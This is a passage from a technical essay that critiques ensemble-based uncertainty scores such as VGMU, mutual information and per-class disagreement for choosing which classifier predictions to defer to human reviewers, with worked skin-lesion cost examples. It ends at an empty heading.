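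Their accuracies were about 84–88% on CIFAR-10 and 49–57% on CIFAR-100, which is low for this kind of network. Gillis and colleagues reached about 96% and 77% with the same architecture in their 2025 paper. There they trained for 250 or 350 passes through the data at a lower learning rate, whereas in 2026 they stopped once the validation loss had not improved for five passes.

The difference matters because, in another finding from 2025, the heads of a last-layer ensemble tended to converge with long training until they made nearly the same predictions. When that happens, s₁ and s₂ approach zero and VGMU becomes the maximum-probability score, except at near ties. Results from the less accurate networks may therefore overstate how much the gate would contribute in a system worth deploying.

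Gillis and colleagues compared VGMU with mutual information and the two pairwise divergences using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores put the cases in the same order and 0 when the orders have no overall relation. The correlations ranged from 0.93 to 0.997 on CIFAR-10 and were lower on CIFAR-100. For ten heads on CIFAR-100, the correlation was 0.85 with Jensen-Shannon divergence, 0.81 with mutual information and 0.57 with Kullback-Leibler divergence. For 100 heads, the correlation with Kullback-Leibler divergence fell to 0.28.

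Gillis and colleagues attribute the gap to ensemble members agreeing on the leading classes but disagreeing about the unlikely ones. This can only partly explain the lowest figures, because mutual information and Jensen-Shannon divergence also cover all 100 classes, yet they stayed much closer to VGMU with ten heads. Kullback-Leibler divergence has no upper limit, which probably accounts for some of its difference from VGMU.

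The paper also explains the gap with an axiom that requires epistemic uncertainty to stay the same when an ensemble's average changes but its spread doesn't. But the paper acknowledges that the pairwise divergences satisfy this axiom too, so the axiom cannot explain why VGMU behaves differently from them.

Gillis and colleagues treat the high correlations between VGMU and other scores on CIFAR-10 as evidence that VGMU captures similar uncertainty, but in the preprint they call the low correlations on CIFAR-100 "a deliberate design choice rather than a limitation". If both interpretations are accepted, no correlation could count against VGMU. When two scores rank a pair of cases differently, only the labels can show which score is better. For last-layer ensembles on CIFAR-100, the reported Kendall's τ, another rank measure, was 0.685 between VGMU and Jensen-Shannon divergence, which means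 that they put about 16% of all pairs in opposite orders. On CIFAR-10 the figure was about 3%.

Even the high correlations are weak evidence about the gate. When the average probability of a class is 0.99, the members can disagree only slightly, with a standard deviation that cannot be much more than 0.10, whereas at an average of 0.50 it can be about 0.50. Easy cases therefore tend to get low scores from every measure, and CIFAR-10 consists mostly of easy cases. The plain maximum-probability score might correlate with mutual information almost as well as VGMU does. Gillis and colleagues include neither that score nor the plain top-two margin in their comparisons, so their results don't show what the standard deviations add.

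The omission is more serious because VGMU and the maximum-probability score may be nearly the same for some of their ensembles. In their plots of CIFAR-100 images for five-member ensembles, the Monte Carlo dropout ensembles mostly had large margins and low standard deviations, which make the penalty negligible. Deep ensembles had substantial standard deviations even at large margins, so they would be a better test of the gate.

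Three training runs are also few for comparing two scores. *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (2026) includes risk-coverage curves for 50 independently trained classifiers, with cases ranked by a variance-based score. The ranking varied substantially between runs. Averaging an ensemble may make the ranking steadier than it was for these single networks, but a small difference between two scores over three runs is still weak evidence.

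### Concentration is not accuracy

Gillis and colleagues also report the cumulative area under the curve, which they call AUCc. They sort the cases from the highest score to the lowest and plot the cumulative share of the total score against the share of cases counted. The area under this curve is 0.5 if every case has the same score and approaches 1 if a few cases have nearly all of the total.

They interpret a high AUCc as a sign that uncertainty is concentrated on difficult cases, but the calculation uses no labels. It measures only how concentrated the scores are, so the model could be correct on all the highest-scoring cases. Suppose five cases have scores of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The AUCc is 0.68 whether the model's only error is on the case scored 0.5 or on one scored 0.1. If you square all five scores, the AUCc rises to 0.82, although the operator would still defer the cases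 in the same order.

A higher AUCc isn't necessarily better, either. A score with perfect hindsight, which is 1 for every error and 0 for every correct prediction, has an AUCc of 1 − e/2, where e is the error rate. For the ten-head ensemble on CIFAR-100, with an error rate of about 46%, that is 0.77. A useless score that gave 1 to one random image and 0 to all the others would have an AUCc of almost 1.

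On CIFAR-10, VGMU had an AUCc of 0.885 to 0.907 in the three main comparisons, slightly above the other scores, which had 0.868 to 0.890. On CIFAR-100, it was lower than all of them with ten dropout passes and with ten heads. With ten heads, its AUCc was 0.628, compared with 0.668 for pairwise Kullback-Leibler divergence. VGMU was slightly ahead with a combined ensemble of 100 members, at 0.731 against 0.721 to 0.723, but Gillis and colleagues say this difference is within the variation between runs. None of these figures is evidence for or against VGMU as a deferral score, because none of them takes prediction errors into account.

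The natural test would be to defer the cases with the highest VGMU and measure the error rate on the rest. Neither the 2026 paper nor its supplement has a risk-coverage curve, an AURC or any other result of this kind. Gillis and colleagues already had the ensembles and had used the labels to compute accuracy, so the test would have required only sorting the cases by VGMU and counting the errors among those not deferred.

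### What the authors now claim

According to the abstract of the February preprint, the method "matches or exceeds state-of-the-art information-theoretic baselines". In the published conclusion, Gillis and colleagues claim only that it matches them with a fraction of the computation, without improving on them uniformly, and they call it a complement to measures over all classes rather than a replacement. The published wording fits the results better. VGMU matched or beat the other scores in most tests of telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones, but that is a different task from finding errors among ordinary cases. Without a test on errors, even the claim that VGMU matches the baselines is unsupported for deferral.

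The published paper also lists three situations in which using only the top two classes is inappropriate:

- problems with many classes where the uncertainty that matters for the decision lies in the tail
- tasks that need the whole set of probabilities, including decisions in which the penalty depends on which class the error involves
- detection of unfamiliar inputs that mainly change the probabilities of tail classes

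For these, Gillis and colleagues suggest adding a term that covers all classes. They also name severe class imbalance as an unsolved problem, because the margin may be poorly defined and the ensemble members may disagree about a class simply from having seen few examples of it. Such imbalance is common in medical screening, where the diseases that matter most can be among the rarest in the training data.

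These exceptions cover much of the work that an organisation would want humans to review. The second is easy to recognise in advance because the organisation knows which errors it most wants to avoid. The first is harder to recognise, and VGMU does not help detect it. If the ensemble members agree on the top two classes and disagree only about how to divide the remaining probability among the other classes, the score stays low whether or not that disagreement matters.

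## Checking whether disagreement about unlikely classes matters

Three small ensembles show how much VGMU, mutual information and pairwise divergence can differ depending on which classes the members disagree about. Each ensemble has four members and six classes, and the members' average probabilities are 0.80 for the top class, 0.10 for the runner-up and 0.025 for each of the four tail classes.

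In the unanimous ensemble, all four members give these probabilities. In the tail-split ensemble, all four give the leading classes 0.80 and 0.10, but each member puts 0.097 on a different tail class and 0.001 on each of the other three. In the dissenter ensemble, three members give the leading classes 0.95 and 0.02, the fourth gives them 0.35 and 0.34, and each member spreads the rest evenly over the tail.

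| Ensemble | Maximum-probability score | VGMU | Mutual information | Pairwise Kullback-Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Tail-split | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.12 nats | 0.44 nats |
| Dissenter | 0.20 | 0.375 | 0.19 nats | 0.54 nats |

If the average is right, each of the three predictions has a 20% chance of error. VGMU, mutual information and pairwise divergence all rank the dissenter case first for deferral to a human. Their rankings differ only in whether the tail-split case comes before the unanimous one.

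### What a split in the tail could reveal

If the average is right and all errors cost the same, Chow's rule treats the three cases alike, and VGMU should not raise the dissenter's score to 0.375.

An operator may not know how much weight each ensemble member deserves, but if the members disagree only about the tail, the weights do not affect the estimated chance of error. This is a better reason to concentrate on the leading classes than the claim by Gillis and colleagues that distant classes have no bearing on the decision. In the dissenter ensemble, three members put the chance of error at 5% and the fourth puts it at 65%. The average is 20% with equal weights, but 35% if the fourth member gets half the weight. In the tail-split ensemble, every member puts the chance of error at 20%, so changing the weights cannot move the average. The members disagree only about which class is correct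 if the prediction is wrong.

Disagreement about the unlikely classes can still matter if all four members are wrong to give the top class 80%. Networks that learn from the same images can share a mistake. For example, they may all have learned to treat a certain background as a sign of a harmless mole. Their agreement on the top class would then be misleading, and their disagreement about the other classes might reveal the mistake. For a familiar kind of image, all the members have learned roughly the same alternatives from the training examples, such as a dog when the picture is probably a cat. If one member's main alternative is a truck and another's is a frog, the image may be unlike anything in the training data.

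The networks could also disagree about an unlikely class on familiar images, because they have little evidence from which to learn its probability. A class with a true probability of 2.5% turns up only about once in forty similar training images. Experiments would be needed to find out which explanation is more common, and the answer could differ between datasets.

An operator can measure the tail split by calculating mutual information twice, first over all classes and then with each case's tail classes merged into one:

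Tail split = MI(all classes) − MI(tail merged)

Merging the tail classes removes disagreement about how to divide the tail but keeps disagreement about its total probability. In the tail-split ensemble, merging reduces mutual information from 0.12 to zero, so the tail split accounts for all of it. In the dissenter ensemble, mutual information stays at 0.19, so the tail split is zero, even though the fourth member gives the tail 31% and the others give it 3%. VGMU already reflects that difference through the leading classes.

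The operator can then take held-out cases with about the same maximum-probability score and check whether the model is wrong more often on those with a large tail split than on those with a small one. This needs a lot of data. If the error rates are 25% and 20%, the operator needs about 1,100 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

The tail split is also at most the tail's average total multiplied by the logarithm of the number of tail classes or the number of members, whichever is smaller. With five members and a tail total of 1%, it cannot exceed 0.016 nats. The tail alone will therefore rarely raise mutual information enough for a confident prediction to be deferred to a human.

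### How pairwise divergence magnifies tiny probabilities

Pairwise Kullback-Leibler divergence has no such limit. Suppose each member of the tail-split ensemble lowers its 0.001 probabilities to one in a million and adds the difference to its preferred tail class. Hardly any decision could depend on this change. Mutual information rises only from 0.12 to 0.14 nats, but pairwise divergence rises from 0.44 to 1.15, well above the dissenter case's 0.54.

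This is because the divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio between two members' probabilities. If one member gives a class nearly 10% and another gives it almost nothing, dividing the smaller probability by a thousand adds about 0.7 nats to their divergence. If the smaller probability reaches zero, the divergence is infinite. Software can avoid this by adding a small constant to each probability, but the score then depends on the constant.

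Mutual information compares each member with the average instead. The average includes the member itself, so with four members the average probability of a class is at least a quarter of any member's, and the logarithm of the member's probability divided by the average cannot exceed ln 4. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of approximating the unknown true probabilities and notes that only the average guarantees a finite result.

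A high pairwise divergence can therefore mean that the members disagree substantially about a plausible class, or that they disagree about whether a very unlikely class has a probability of one in a thousand or one in a million. An operator who wants to include unlikely classes has good reason to prefer mutual information or Jensen-Shannon divergence, because both have upper limits.

### The dispute over mutual information

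*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* criticises mutual information for measuring conflict between ensemble members rather than ignorance, and for changing when the members' probabilities shift up or down without spreading out. For example, mutual information is 0.039 bits when the probabilities for a class are spread evenly from 0.30 to 0.70, but 0.043 bits when they are spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85, a range of the same width. The paper gives 0.08 for the second range, about twice what the formula yields.

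This property gives extra weight to disagreement about improbable classes. With two classes, if one member gives the first class 45% and another gives it 55%, their mutual information is 0.005 nats. If both probabilities rise by 40 points, to 85% and 95%, mutual information nearly triples because the second class is now improbable and the members' probabilities for it differ by a factor of three. Pairwise Kullback-Leibler divergence also triples, from 0.020 to 0.060. Gillis and colleagues list both measures as unaffected by such shifts, but both change in this example.

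Whether the extra weight is a flaw depends on the loss. Forecasters scored by logarithmic loss should care whether a class is given a probability of 0.1% or 1%, because if that class occurs, the penalty is 2.3 nats higher at 0.1%. If an operator only counts errors, the difference changes the expected error rate by at most 0.9 percentage points, the same as the difference between 50% and 50.9%. The criticism is therefore justified when all errors are equally serious.

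The paper is also wrong to object that mutual information can fall when a learner's beliefs spread out around the same average. Mutual information is the entropy of the average belief minus the average entropy of the individual beliefs. If the average belief stays fixed, the first term does not change, and the second cannot rise because entropy is concave. Mutual information can therefore only rise or stay the same. The paper's example does not test the claim, because it moves the average from 0.70 to 0.50. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) repeats the claim when it lists the advantages of its own score.

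*Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* argues instead that mutual information understates disagreement, because it treats the average as if it were the true model. In the tail-split ensemble, the average gives every tail class 2.5%, although no member does. If one of the members is right, one tail class has a probability of 9.7% and the others have almost none. Since any member could be the true model, the paper compares each one with every other, using pairwise Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is why the tail-split ensemble scores 0.44 on that measure and only 0.12 on mutual information.

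The argument is about how far a randomly chosen ensemble member may be from the truth, but a deferral system that uses an ensemble normally acts only on the top class of the averaged prediction. The follow-up by Schweighofer and colleagues supports this distinction between a single member and the average. They trained ten networks on each of four image collections and tested which measures were best for choosing the predictions to keep. The best measure depended on whether the prediction came from a single network or from the average.

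For the average, they summarised accuracy over coverage levels from 50% to 100%. Disagreement on its own was worse than entropy at finding errors. Entropy scored 90.23, mutual information 90.07 and pairwise Kullback-Leibler divergence 89.78. Adding reverse mutual information to entropy gave the best score, 90.30, but the gain of 0.07 is hardly larger than the variation between runs, about 0.05. The comparison does not include the maximum-probability score, which is the best choice in theory when all errors count equally.

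### Evidence from unfamiliar inputs

Disagreement about unlikely classes may help distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Researchers usually test this by training on one dataset and testing on a mix of inputs from that dataset and another. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so scores assigned at random would give an AUC of about 0.5.

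Gillis and colleagues trained networks on the house numbers of SVHN and tested them on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. With five output heads, VGMU had an AUC of 0.941, and mutual information and Jensen-Shannon divergence differed from it by no more than the variation between runs. Pairwise Kullback-Leibler divergence had a false positive rate of 25.6% at a 95% detection rate, compared with 17.3% for VGMU. With 100 heads, the AUC was 0.891 for pairwise Kullback-Leibler divergence and about 0.92 for VGMU and Jensen-Shannon divergence. Gillis and colleagues attribute the пoorer results of Kullback-Leibler divergence to its lack of an upper bound, which amplifies disagreement about unlikely classes.

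VGMU had a clearer lead with several heads and random dropout combined. Its AUC was 0.934 regardless of the number of heads and passes, about 0.02 above the scores that use all classes. Ignoring the unlikely classes did no harm on this pair of datasets. But the comparison again leaves out the maximum-probability score, so we can't tell whether VGMU did well because of the members' disagreement about the top two classes or simply because of the top probability.

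Toure and Stephens do include the maximum-probability score. For each class, their own score divides the variance of its probability across the members by twice its average probability. The sum of these scores over all classes approximates mutual information. One of their tests trains networks on FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing, then shows them handwritten Japanese characters from KMNIST. The other trains networks to predict whether intensive-care patients will die, then gives them data from newborns. The table shows the AUC for each, averaged over five runs.

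| Score | Clothing to characters, 10 classes | Adult patients to newborns, 2 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-probability score | 0.665 | 0.688 |
| Sum of the variances | 0.710 | 0.778 |
| Mutual information | 0.724 | 0.802 |
| Sum of the per-class scores | 0.735 | 0.815 |

Mutual information and the summed per-class score clearly beat the maximum-probability score on the clothing data, but this is not enough to show that using all the classes helps. The order is the same for the patients, where there are only two classes and so no tail, and mutual information's lead over the maximum-probability score is larger there (0.114 compared with 0.059). Disagreement about the leading classes can evidently produce such a gain by itself.

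The result for the sum of the variances supports the same conclusion. A class with a low average probability can have only a small variance, so the leading classes usually contribute most of the sum. On the clothing images, the sum achieves about three quarters of mutual information's gain. The remaining quarter could come from the extra weight that mutual information gives to improbable classes, but the difference of 0.014 is only slightly larger than the variation between runs.

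Neither paper separates disagreement about unlikely classes from disagreement about the leading ones. Gillis and colleagues compare a score that ignores disagreement about unlikely classes with scores that combine both kinds. Toure and Stephens compare combined scores with one that ignores disagreement altogether. Either team could have separated the two kinds by merging the unlikely classes and recalculating mutual information.

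*Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* took networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and tested them on photographs of other kinds of objects. Although pairwise Kullback-Leibler divergence had done poorly on house numbers, here it had a higher AUC than mutual information with dropout (0.720 against 0.682) and with ensembles of last layers (0.605 against 0.561). With an ensemble of different pretrained networks, the two were practically equal (0.718 and 0.717). Sensitivity to very small probabilities may help when there are many classes and hurt when there are few, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

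The broader comparison by Schweighofer and colleagues weakens the case for using any kind of disagreement to detect unfamiliar images. In 16 pairings of familiar and unfamiliar image collections, a measure of pure disagreement came first only once, and entropy and other measures of total uncertainty generally did better. But when the researchers corrupted familiar CIFAR-10 images to different degrees, measures of disagreement were better than the others at detecting moderate corruption and did about as well at the highest level. Moderate corruption is probably closer to what a deployed system receives, since a clinic is more likely to upload a badly lit photograph of a mole than a picture of an unrelated object.

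An operator who expects unfamiliar inputs should test with examples of the kind the system is likely to receive, because a good result on pictures of house numbers and animals is weak evidence of how well the system will handle images from a new camera.

### Disagreement that the average already reflects

For errors on familiar inputs, averaging the ensemble members' probabilities already captures much of the benefit of disagreement. In *Top-Ambiguity Samples Matter*, Ding, Cao and Luo investigated why ensembles are better than single networks at deciding which predictions to keep. They split the test cases in half by how far the members' probabilities were from the average. Then they used the ensemble for one half and a single member for the other, and ranked all the cases by their highest probability.

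Using the ensemble only on the half with more disagreement gave almost the same risk-coverage curve as using it everywhere. Using it only on the other half gave almost the same curve as a single network. Both results held on three image collections and three language tasks.

Their measure of disagreement covers all classes, but two of the language tasks have only two classes and the third has three. At most one class is left outside the top two, so members cannot disagree about how to divide probability among the unlikely classes. The benefit on these tasks must come from disagreement about the top two classes or about how much probability falls outside them.

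The dissenter ensemble shows how the average captures disagreement. A single member picked at random has a three-in-four chance of giving the top class 95%. Averaging all the members lowers the top class's probability to 80%, which moves the case up the review queue without a separate measure of disagreement. Ding and colleagues prove more generally, under certain assumptions, that ensembles seldom give very high confidence to cases on which their members differ, because an average can be close to 100% only if every member is.

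VGMU then counts the same disagreement again, raising the score from 0.20 to 0.375. Counting it twice is justified only if the average is still too confident in such cases. In the tail-split ensemble, averaging does not change the top probability, so if the tail split does indicate a likely error, the maximum-probability score does not reflect it.

### When models grow or the operator recalibrates them

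Low disagreement is less reassuring in larger models. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2025) trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10, grouped them, and treated each group's average as one ensemble member. As the groups grew, their averages converged and the mutual information between them shrank. Mutual information also became gradually less useful for identifying images of house numbers as unfamiliar.

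The same would happen to the tail-split ensemble if each of its members were the average of many such networks. All the members would then give each tail class about 2.5%, so they would appear to agree. The individual networks would still disagree as much as before, and the chance of error would be the same.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network may behave like an ensemble internally, which would explain a similar decline in single large models. In ten-member ensembles trained on handwritten digits, making the networks' inner layer 128 times as wide reduced the average mutual information from 0.040 to 0.010 on ordinary digits and from 0.228 to 0.110 on unfamiliar images of clothing. Accuracy changed little, and the AUC for telling digits from clothing rose slightly, from 0.824 to 0.848. A disagreement threshold chosen for a small model could therefore defer far too few cases after an upgrade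 to a larger one, even if the score still ranks them usefully.

Calibration can also change how much unlikely classes matter. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) adjusts an ensemble with two constants, chosen to minimise the logarithmic loss on held-out cases. The first makes every member more or less confident. The second increases or reduces disagreement between members by moving their logits further from their average or closer to it. *JUCAL* then averages the adjusted members.

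This lets tail disagreement affect the maximum-probability score. Suppose the first constant leaves the members' confidence unchanged and the second moves their logits 20% further from the average. The unanimous ensemble still gives its top class 80%, but the dissenter ensemble's figure falls to 78% and the tail-split ensemble's to 73%. An operator who ranks cases by the adjusted probability would therefore review the tail-split case first, the opposite of VGMU's order. The tail-split ensemble changes most because 0.097 and 0.001 are far apart on the logarithmic scale of the logits, which also inflates pairwise Kullback-Leibler divergence.

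JUCAL improved the ranking of uncertain cases on most of the text-classification datasets that Heiss and colleagues tested. Recalibrating only the averaged prediction left the ranking unchanged. But adjusting each member's confidence before averaging, without the second constant that adjusts disagreement, also improved one of their two ranking measures on every dataset, so the adjustment to disagreement doesn't explain all of JUCAL's improvement.

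The second constant also applies to every class. If a value above 1 fits the held-out cases best, the reason may be that disagreement about the leading classes should count for more, but disagreement about the tail classes gets the same extra weight whether or not it should. An operator who uses JUCAL should still check whether predictions with large disagreement about the tail classes are wrong as often as their new probabilities imply.

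## Choosing a score when some errors cost far more than others

Calling a keratosis a mole does a patient little harm because both are benign, but calling a melanoma a mole can be fatal. A single cost for every error cannot express this difference. An operator needs a cost L(y, k) for each pair of classes, where y is the true class and k is the prediction. The expected cost of predicting k is then

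R(k) = Σ p(y) L(y, k)

where the sum runs over all true classes y. The best prediction is the class with the lowest R(k). If a review costs c, the operator should defer when even that prediction costs more:

min R(k) > c

If every error costs 1, R(k) equals 1 − p(k) and the rule becomes Chow's rule. Franc and colleagues state the general rule for any set of costs. They also cover classifiers whose predictions the operator cannot change, such as a purchased system that always reports its most likely class. With such a classifier, the operator defers when the expected cost of its prediction exceeds c.

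### Two photographs with the same margin and entropy

Suppose a classifier has four classes: nevus (an ordinary mole), keratosis and dermatofibroma (two other benign growths), and melanoma. A missed melanoma costs 100, any other error costs 1, and a review costs 1. The classifier gives these probabilities for two photographs:

| | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| Nevus | 0.90 | 0.90 |
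| Keratosis | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Dermatofibroma | 0.04 | 0 |
| Melanoma | 0 | 0.04 |
| Top-two margin | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Maximum-probability score | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.39 nats | 0.39 nats |
| Expected cost of predicting nevus | 0.10 | 4.06 |
| Expected cost of predicting melanoma | 1.00 | 0.96 |

For photograph B, predicting nevus has an expected loss of 0.06 × 1 + 0.04 × 100 = 4.06. If the system always reports its most likely class, the operator should keep the prediction for A and defer B. No threshold on the margin, the maximum-probability score or the entropy can produce that decision, because each score has the same value for both photographs.

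If the system may choose its label, it should call the lesion in photograph B a melanoma, even though that is 96% likely to be wrong, because the expected cost is 0.96 and a review costs 1. Under the assumed costs, a false alarm costs no more than a review, so calling a lesion a melanoma is never worse than reviewing it, and the rule never defers. In a clinic where a false alarm leads to surgery, it should cost more than a dermatologist's review. If a review costs 0.5 instead of 1, the system labels A itself and defers B.

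For a system that reports a benign class as its most likely one, the expected cost with these figures is

R = (1 − p₁) + 99 p(melanoma)

This is the maximum-probability score plus 99 times the probability of melanoma. With a top probability of 0.90 and a review cost of 1, a melanoma probability just over 0.9% is enough to justify a review.

### Why including every class is not enough

Suppose a classifier gives two photographs the same probabilities, except that the values for dermatofibroma and melanoma are swapped. Both photographs have the same entropy, because entropy adds up the same terms in a different order. Their mutual information and pairwise divergence also match if the values are swapped in every ensemble member. These scores include the classes outside the top two but treat them all alike, so replacing the margin with entropy adds no protection specific to melanoma.

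Entropy doesn't reflect which errors are more serious, because it is based on logarithmic loss, which depends only on the probability given to the true class, whichever class that is. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the measure of uncertainty should follow from the decision and its loss, so two clinics that weigh errors differently can need different measures for the same probabilities.

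Using the wrong score can be worse than having no reviewers. For example, a classifier might give 500 photographs a 60% probability of nevus and 40% of keratosis, and another 500 a 96% probability of nevus and 4% of melanoma. Predicting nevus then has an expected cost of 0.40 per photograph in the first group and 4.00 in the second, or 2,200 in total. If reviewers have time for 500 photographs, the maximum-probability score defers the first group. The reviews cost 500 and the remaining predictions cost 2,000, so the total rises to 2,500. Deferring the second group would reduce it to 700. The maximum-probability score also raises the average cost of the kept cases from 2.20 to 4.00, even though the system keeps only its more confident predictions. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns that selective risk need not fall as the confidence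 threshold rises unless confidence and loss are suitably related.

The same paper describes a situation in which the top probability is still enough. A system reads fields from a document, and an error in a given field costs L. If the reading has probability q of being correct and a reviewer makes no mistakes, review is cheaper when

q < 1 − c/L

If an error in a payment amount costs 100 times as much as a review, the system should accept its own reading only when its confidence is at least 99%. For a memo line, where an error costs twice as much as a review, 50% is enough. The operator knows which field the system is reading, so setting a separate threshold for each field solves the problem. With skin lesions, the harm from an error depends on the true diagnosis, which the operator doesn't know. No threshold on p₁ can separate photographs A and B.

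### Estimating the costs and the probabilities

A classifier's existing probabilities can lead to better decisions when the decision rule accounts for how harmful each error is. In *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023) asked 12 dermatologists how probable a cancer would have to be before they would treat it, and ten gave complete answers. On 307 malignant or precancerous lesions, choosing the treatment for the network's most likely class led to the wrong treatment for 21.8% of the lesions. Applying the dermatologists' median thresholds to the same network's probabilities reduced this to 5.2%. The threshold method checked the probability of melanoma first, then the total probability of malignancy, then the probabilities of the other two conditions.

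Both methods used the same network, so the improvement came entirely from using probabilities that the first method did not use. The choice was between treatments and did not include deferral to a human, but a deferral score that depends only on the size of the probabilities would leave out the same information.

Low thresholds also lead to the removal of more benign lesions. Barata and colleagues ran another test on photographs from 524 patients, most of whose lesions were moles. Choosing by the most likely class would have removed 5 of the 55 melanomas, and 2 patients would have had more than three benign lesions removed. Using the lowest threshold that any of the dermatologists gave would have removed 27 melanomas, but the number of patients who had more than three benign lesions removed would have risen to 98. With a model that the team trained on the dermatologists' rewards and penalties,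 34 melanomas would have been removed, and 23 patients would have had more than three benign lesions removed. The model also marked 42% of the benign lesions for monitoring, which takes up clinic time.

The best deferral method can depend on how much errors and deferrals cost. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) compares methods on two collections of skin-lesion images that differ from the training data. When an error cost 25 and a deferral 0.5, CALCoDe had an average cost of 1.17, against 2.23 for LCP-VLM. When an error cost 10 and a deferral 5, LCP-VLM had the lower average cost, at 1.46 against 2.01. An operator should therefore decide on a plausible range of costs before comparing scores, then check whether the same score has the lowest average cost across that range.

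Expected cost is also sensitive to small errors in the probabilities. In the melanoma example, an error of one percentage point in the melanoma probability changes the expected cost by about 1, which is the cost of a review. McKenna and Carse (2024), in *Calibrating Where It Matters*, propose concentrating calibration on the range where decisions could change. They adapt temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one constant, chosen to fit the probabilities to held-out cases. They choose the constant using only images that the network considers more likely benign than malignant, because those are the images where a cancer could be missed.

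In a test with two classes, benign and malignant, the average calibration error for images that the network considered benign was 2.6 percentage points before adjustment, 0.8 after ordinary temperature scaling and 0.6 after the modified version. For images that the network considered malignant, the modified version had a larger error than ordinary scaling, 2.9 points against 1.4. That larger error is acceptable if those patients will see a doctor anyway. With a second network, the gain for benign predictions was only about 0.1 points. Even an error of 0.6 points is large when the decision depends on whether the probability of melanoma is above or below 0.9%, so an operator using such a low threshold needs to check the calibration of very small probabilities directly.

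### A disagreement score for each class

An ensemble's expected cost depends only on its average probabilities. This follows from the same averaging that removed disagreement from Chow's rule, and unequal costs don't alter it. But an average of 4% for melanoma may come from five members that all say 4%, or from four that rule melanoma out and one that says 20%. Toure and Stephens argue that mutual information is too coarse for such situations because it doesn't show which classes the members disagree about. Their alternative is to take the per-class score from their tests on unfamiliar inputs and use it without adding it up over the classes:

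C_k = variance / (2 × mean)

where the mean and variance are those of the members' probabilities for class k.

The formula comes from an approximation to mutual information. Entropy has one term for each class, −p ln p, and the second derivative of that term is −1/p. A quadratic approximation around the average therefore gives, for member m,

H(pₘ) ≈ H(p̄) + linear terms − Σ (pₘ(k) − p̄(k))² / (2 p̄(k))

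When we average this over the members, the linear terms cancel because deviations from a mean add up to zero, and the squared deviations become variances. Subtracting the result from H(p̄) leaves

MI ≈ Σ C_k

No term involves two classes at once, so each C_k is that class's approximate share of the mutual information.

Dividing by the mean matters most for rare classes. A probability that averages μ has a variance of at most μ(1 − μ). This limit is 0.25 for a class that averages 50% and 0.0099 for one that averages 1%, so the variance for the rare class stays small even if some members are certain of the class and the others rule it out. A score based on raw variance would therefore tend to score disagreement about a rare disease far lower than disagreement about a common one. The corresponding limit for C_k is (1 − μ)/2, which is 0.25 for the common class and 0.495 for the rare one.

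Now suppose five members give melanoma probabilities of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.20. The mean is 0.04 and the variance is 0.008, using M − 1 in the denominator, so C_k is 0.008/0.08 = 0.10. Toure and Stephens also give a formula for the exact share:

(1/M) Σ pₘ(k) ln (pₘ(k) / p̄(k))

Here it equals 0.2 × 0.20 × ln 5, or 0.064. C_k is more than 50% larger because a quadratic approximation works well only when the members are close to their mean, and the fifth member's probability is five times the mean.

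To detect such failures, Toure and Stephens compare the next term of the approximation with C_k itself. The ratio is

skewness ratio = |m₃| / (3 × mean × variance)

where m₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean. In the example, m₃ is 0.000768 and the ratio is 0.8. They use 0.3 as a warning level but describe it as a practical tolerance that may vary with the task.

When only one member gives melanoma any probability, the ratio does not depend on how high that probability is. With five members, it is 0.8 whether the one member gives melanoma 2% or 90%, provided the other four give it zero. With 30 members, it is about 9. The check therefore flags this kind of case, which is one of the cases an operator would most want the score to handle well.

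An operator could avoid the approximation by using the exact share. Toure and Stephens prefer C_k because the exact share also shrinks towards zero as a class becomes rarer. But C_k no longer approximates mutual information when members disagree sharply about a rare class. If one member in a hundred is certain of melanoma and the rest rule it out, the exact share is 0.046 and C_k is 0.50. Operators may want that extra weight on melanoma, but they have to justify it by the harm of missing a melanoma, not by mutual information.

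### Confusion between safe and critical classes

For cases that the skewness check flags, Toure and Stephens propose another score, cross-boundary epistemic confusion (CBEC). The operator first divides the classes into safe and critical ones. CBEC then adds up, over every pair of a safe class i and a critical class j,

√(C_i C_j) × max(0, −r)

where r is the correlation between the members' probabilities for the two classes. A pair counts only if members that give more to one class tend to give less to the other.

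If the fifth member in the example moves 0.20 of probability from nevus to melanoma, four members give nevus 0.94 and the fifth gives it 0.74. With keratosis fixed at 0.06, the members' average matches the probabilities for photograph B. C_k is 0.0044 for nevus and 0.10 for melanoma, and the correlation between the two classes' probabilities is −1, so CBEC is 0.021. If there were a second cancer class, the 0.20 could come from that class instead. CBEC would then be zero because no safe class's probability would vary, which is sensible if both cancers lead to the same referral.

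However, CBEC and C_k have a weakness that expected cost does not. If all five members give melanoma a probability of 4%, both scores are zero and photograph B goes to the back of the queue, even though its expected cost is 4.06. If the average is correct, the patient is as likely to have melanoma as in the case with the lone dissenter.

The disagreement may not change the decision even when the operator distrusts the average. If the operator gives the fifth member a weight w instead of one fifth, predicting nevus has an expected cost of 0.06 + 20w, which exceeds the review cost of 1 unless w is below about 5%. When a missed melanoma has such a high cost, one credible suspicion justifies a review without any measure of disagreement. Per-class disagreement would be more useful where the expected cost is close to the review cost, or where it shows that the average is systematically too low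 for a rare class.

### The diabetic retinopathy study

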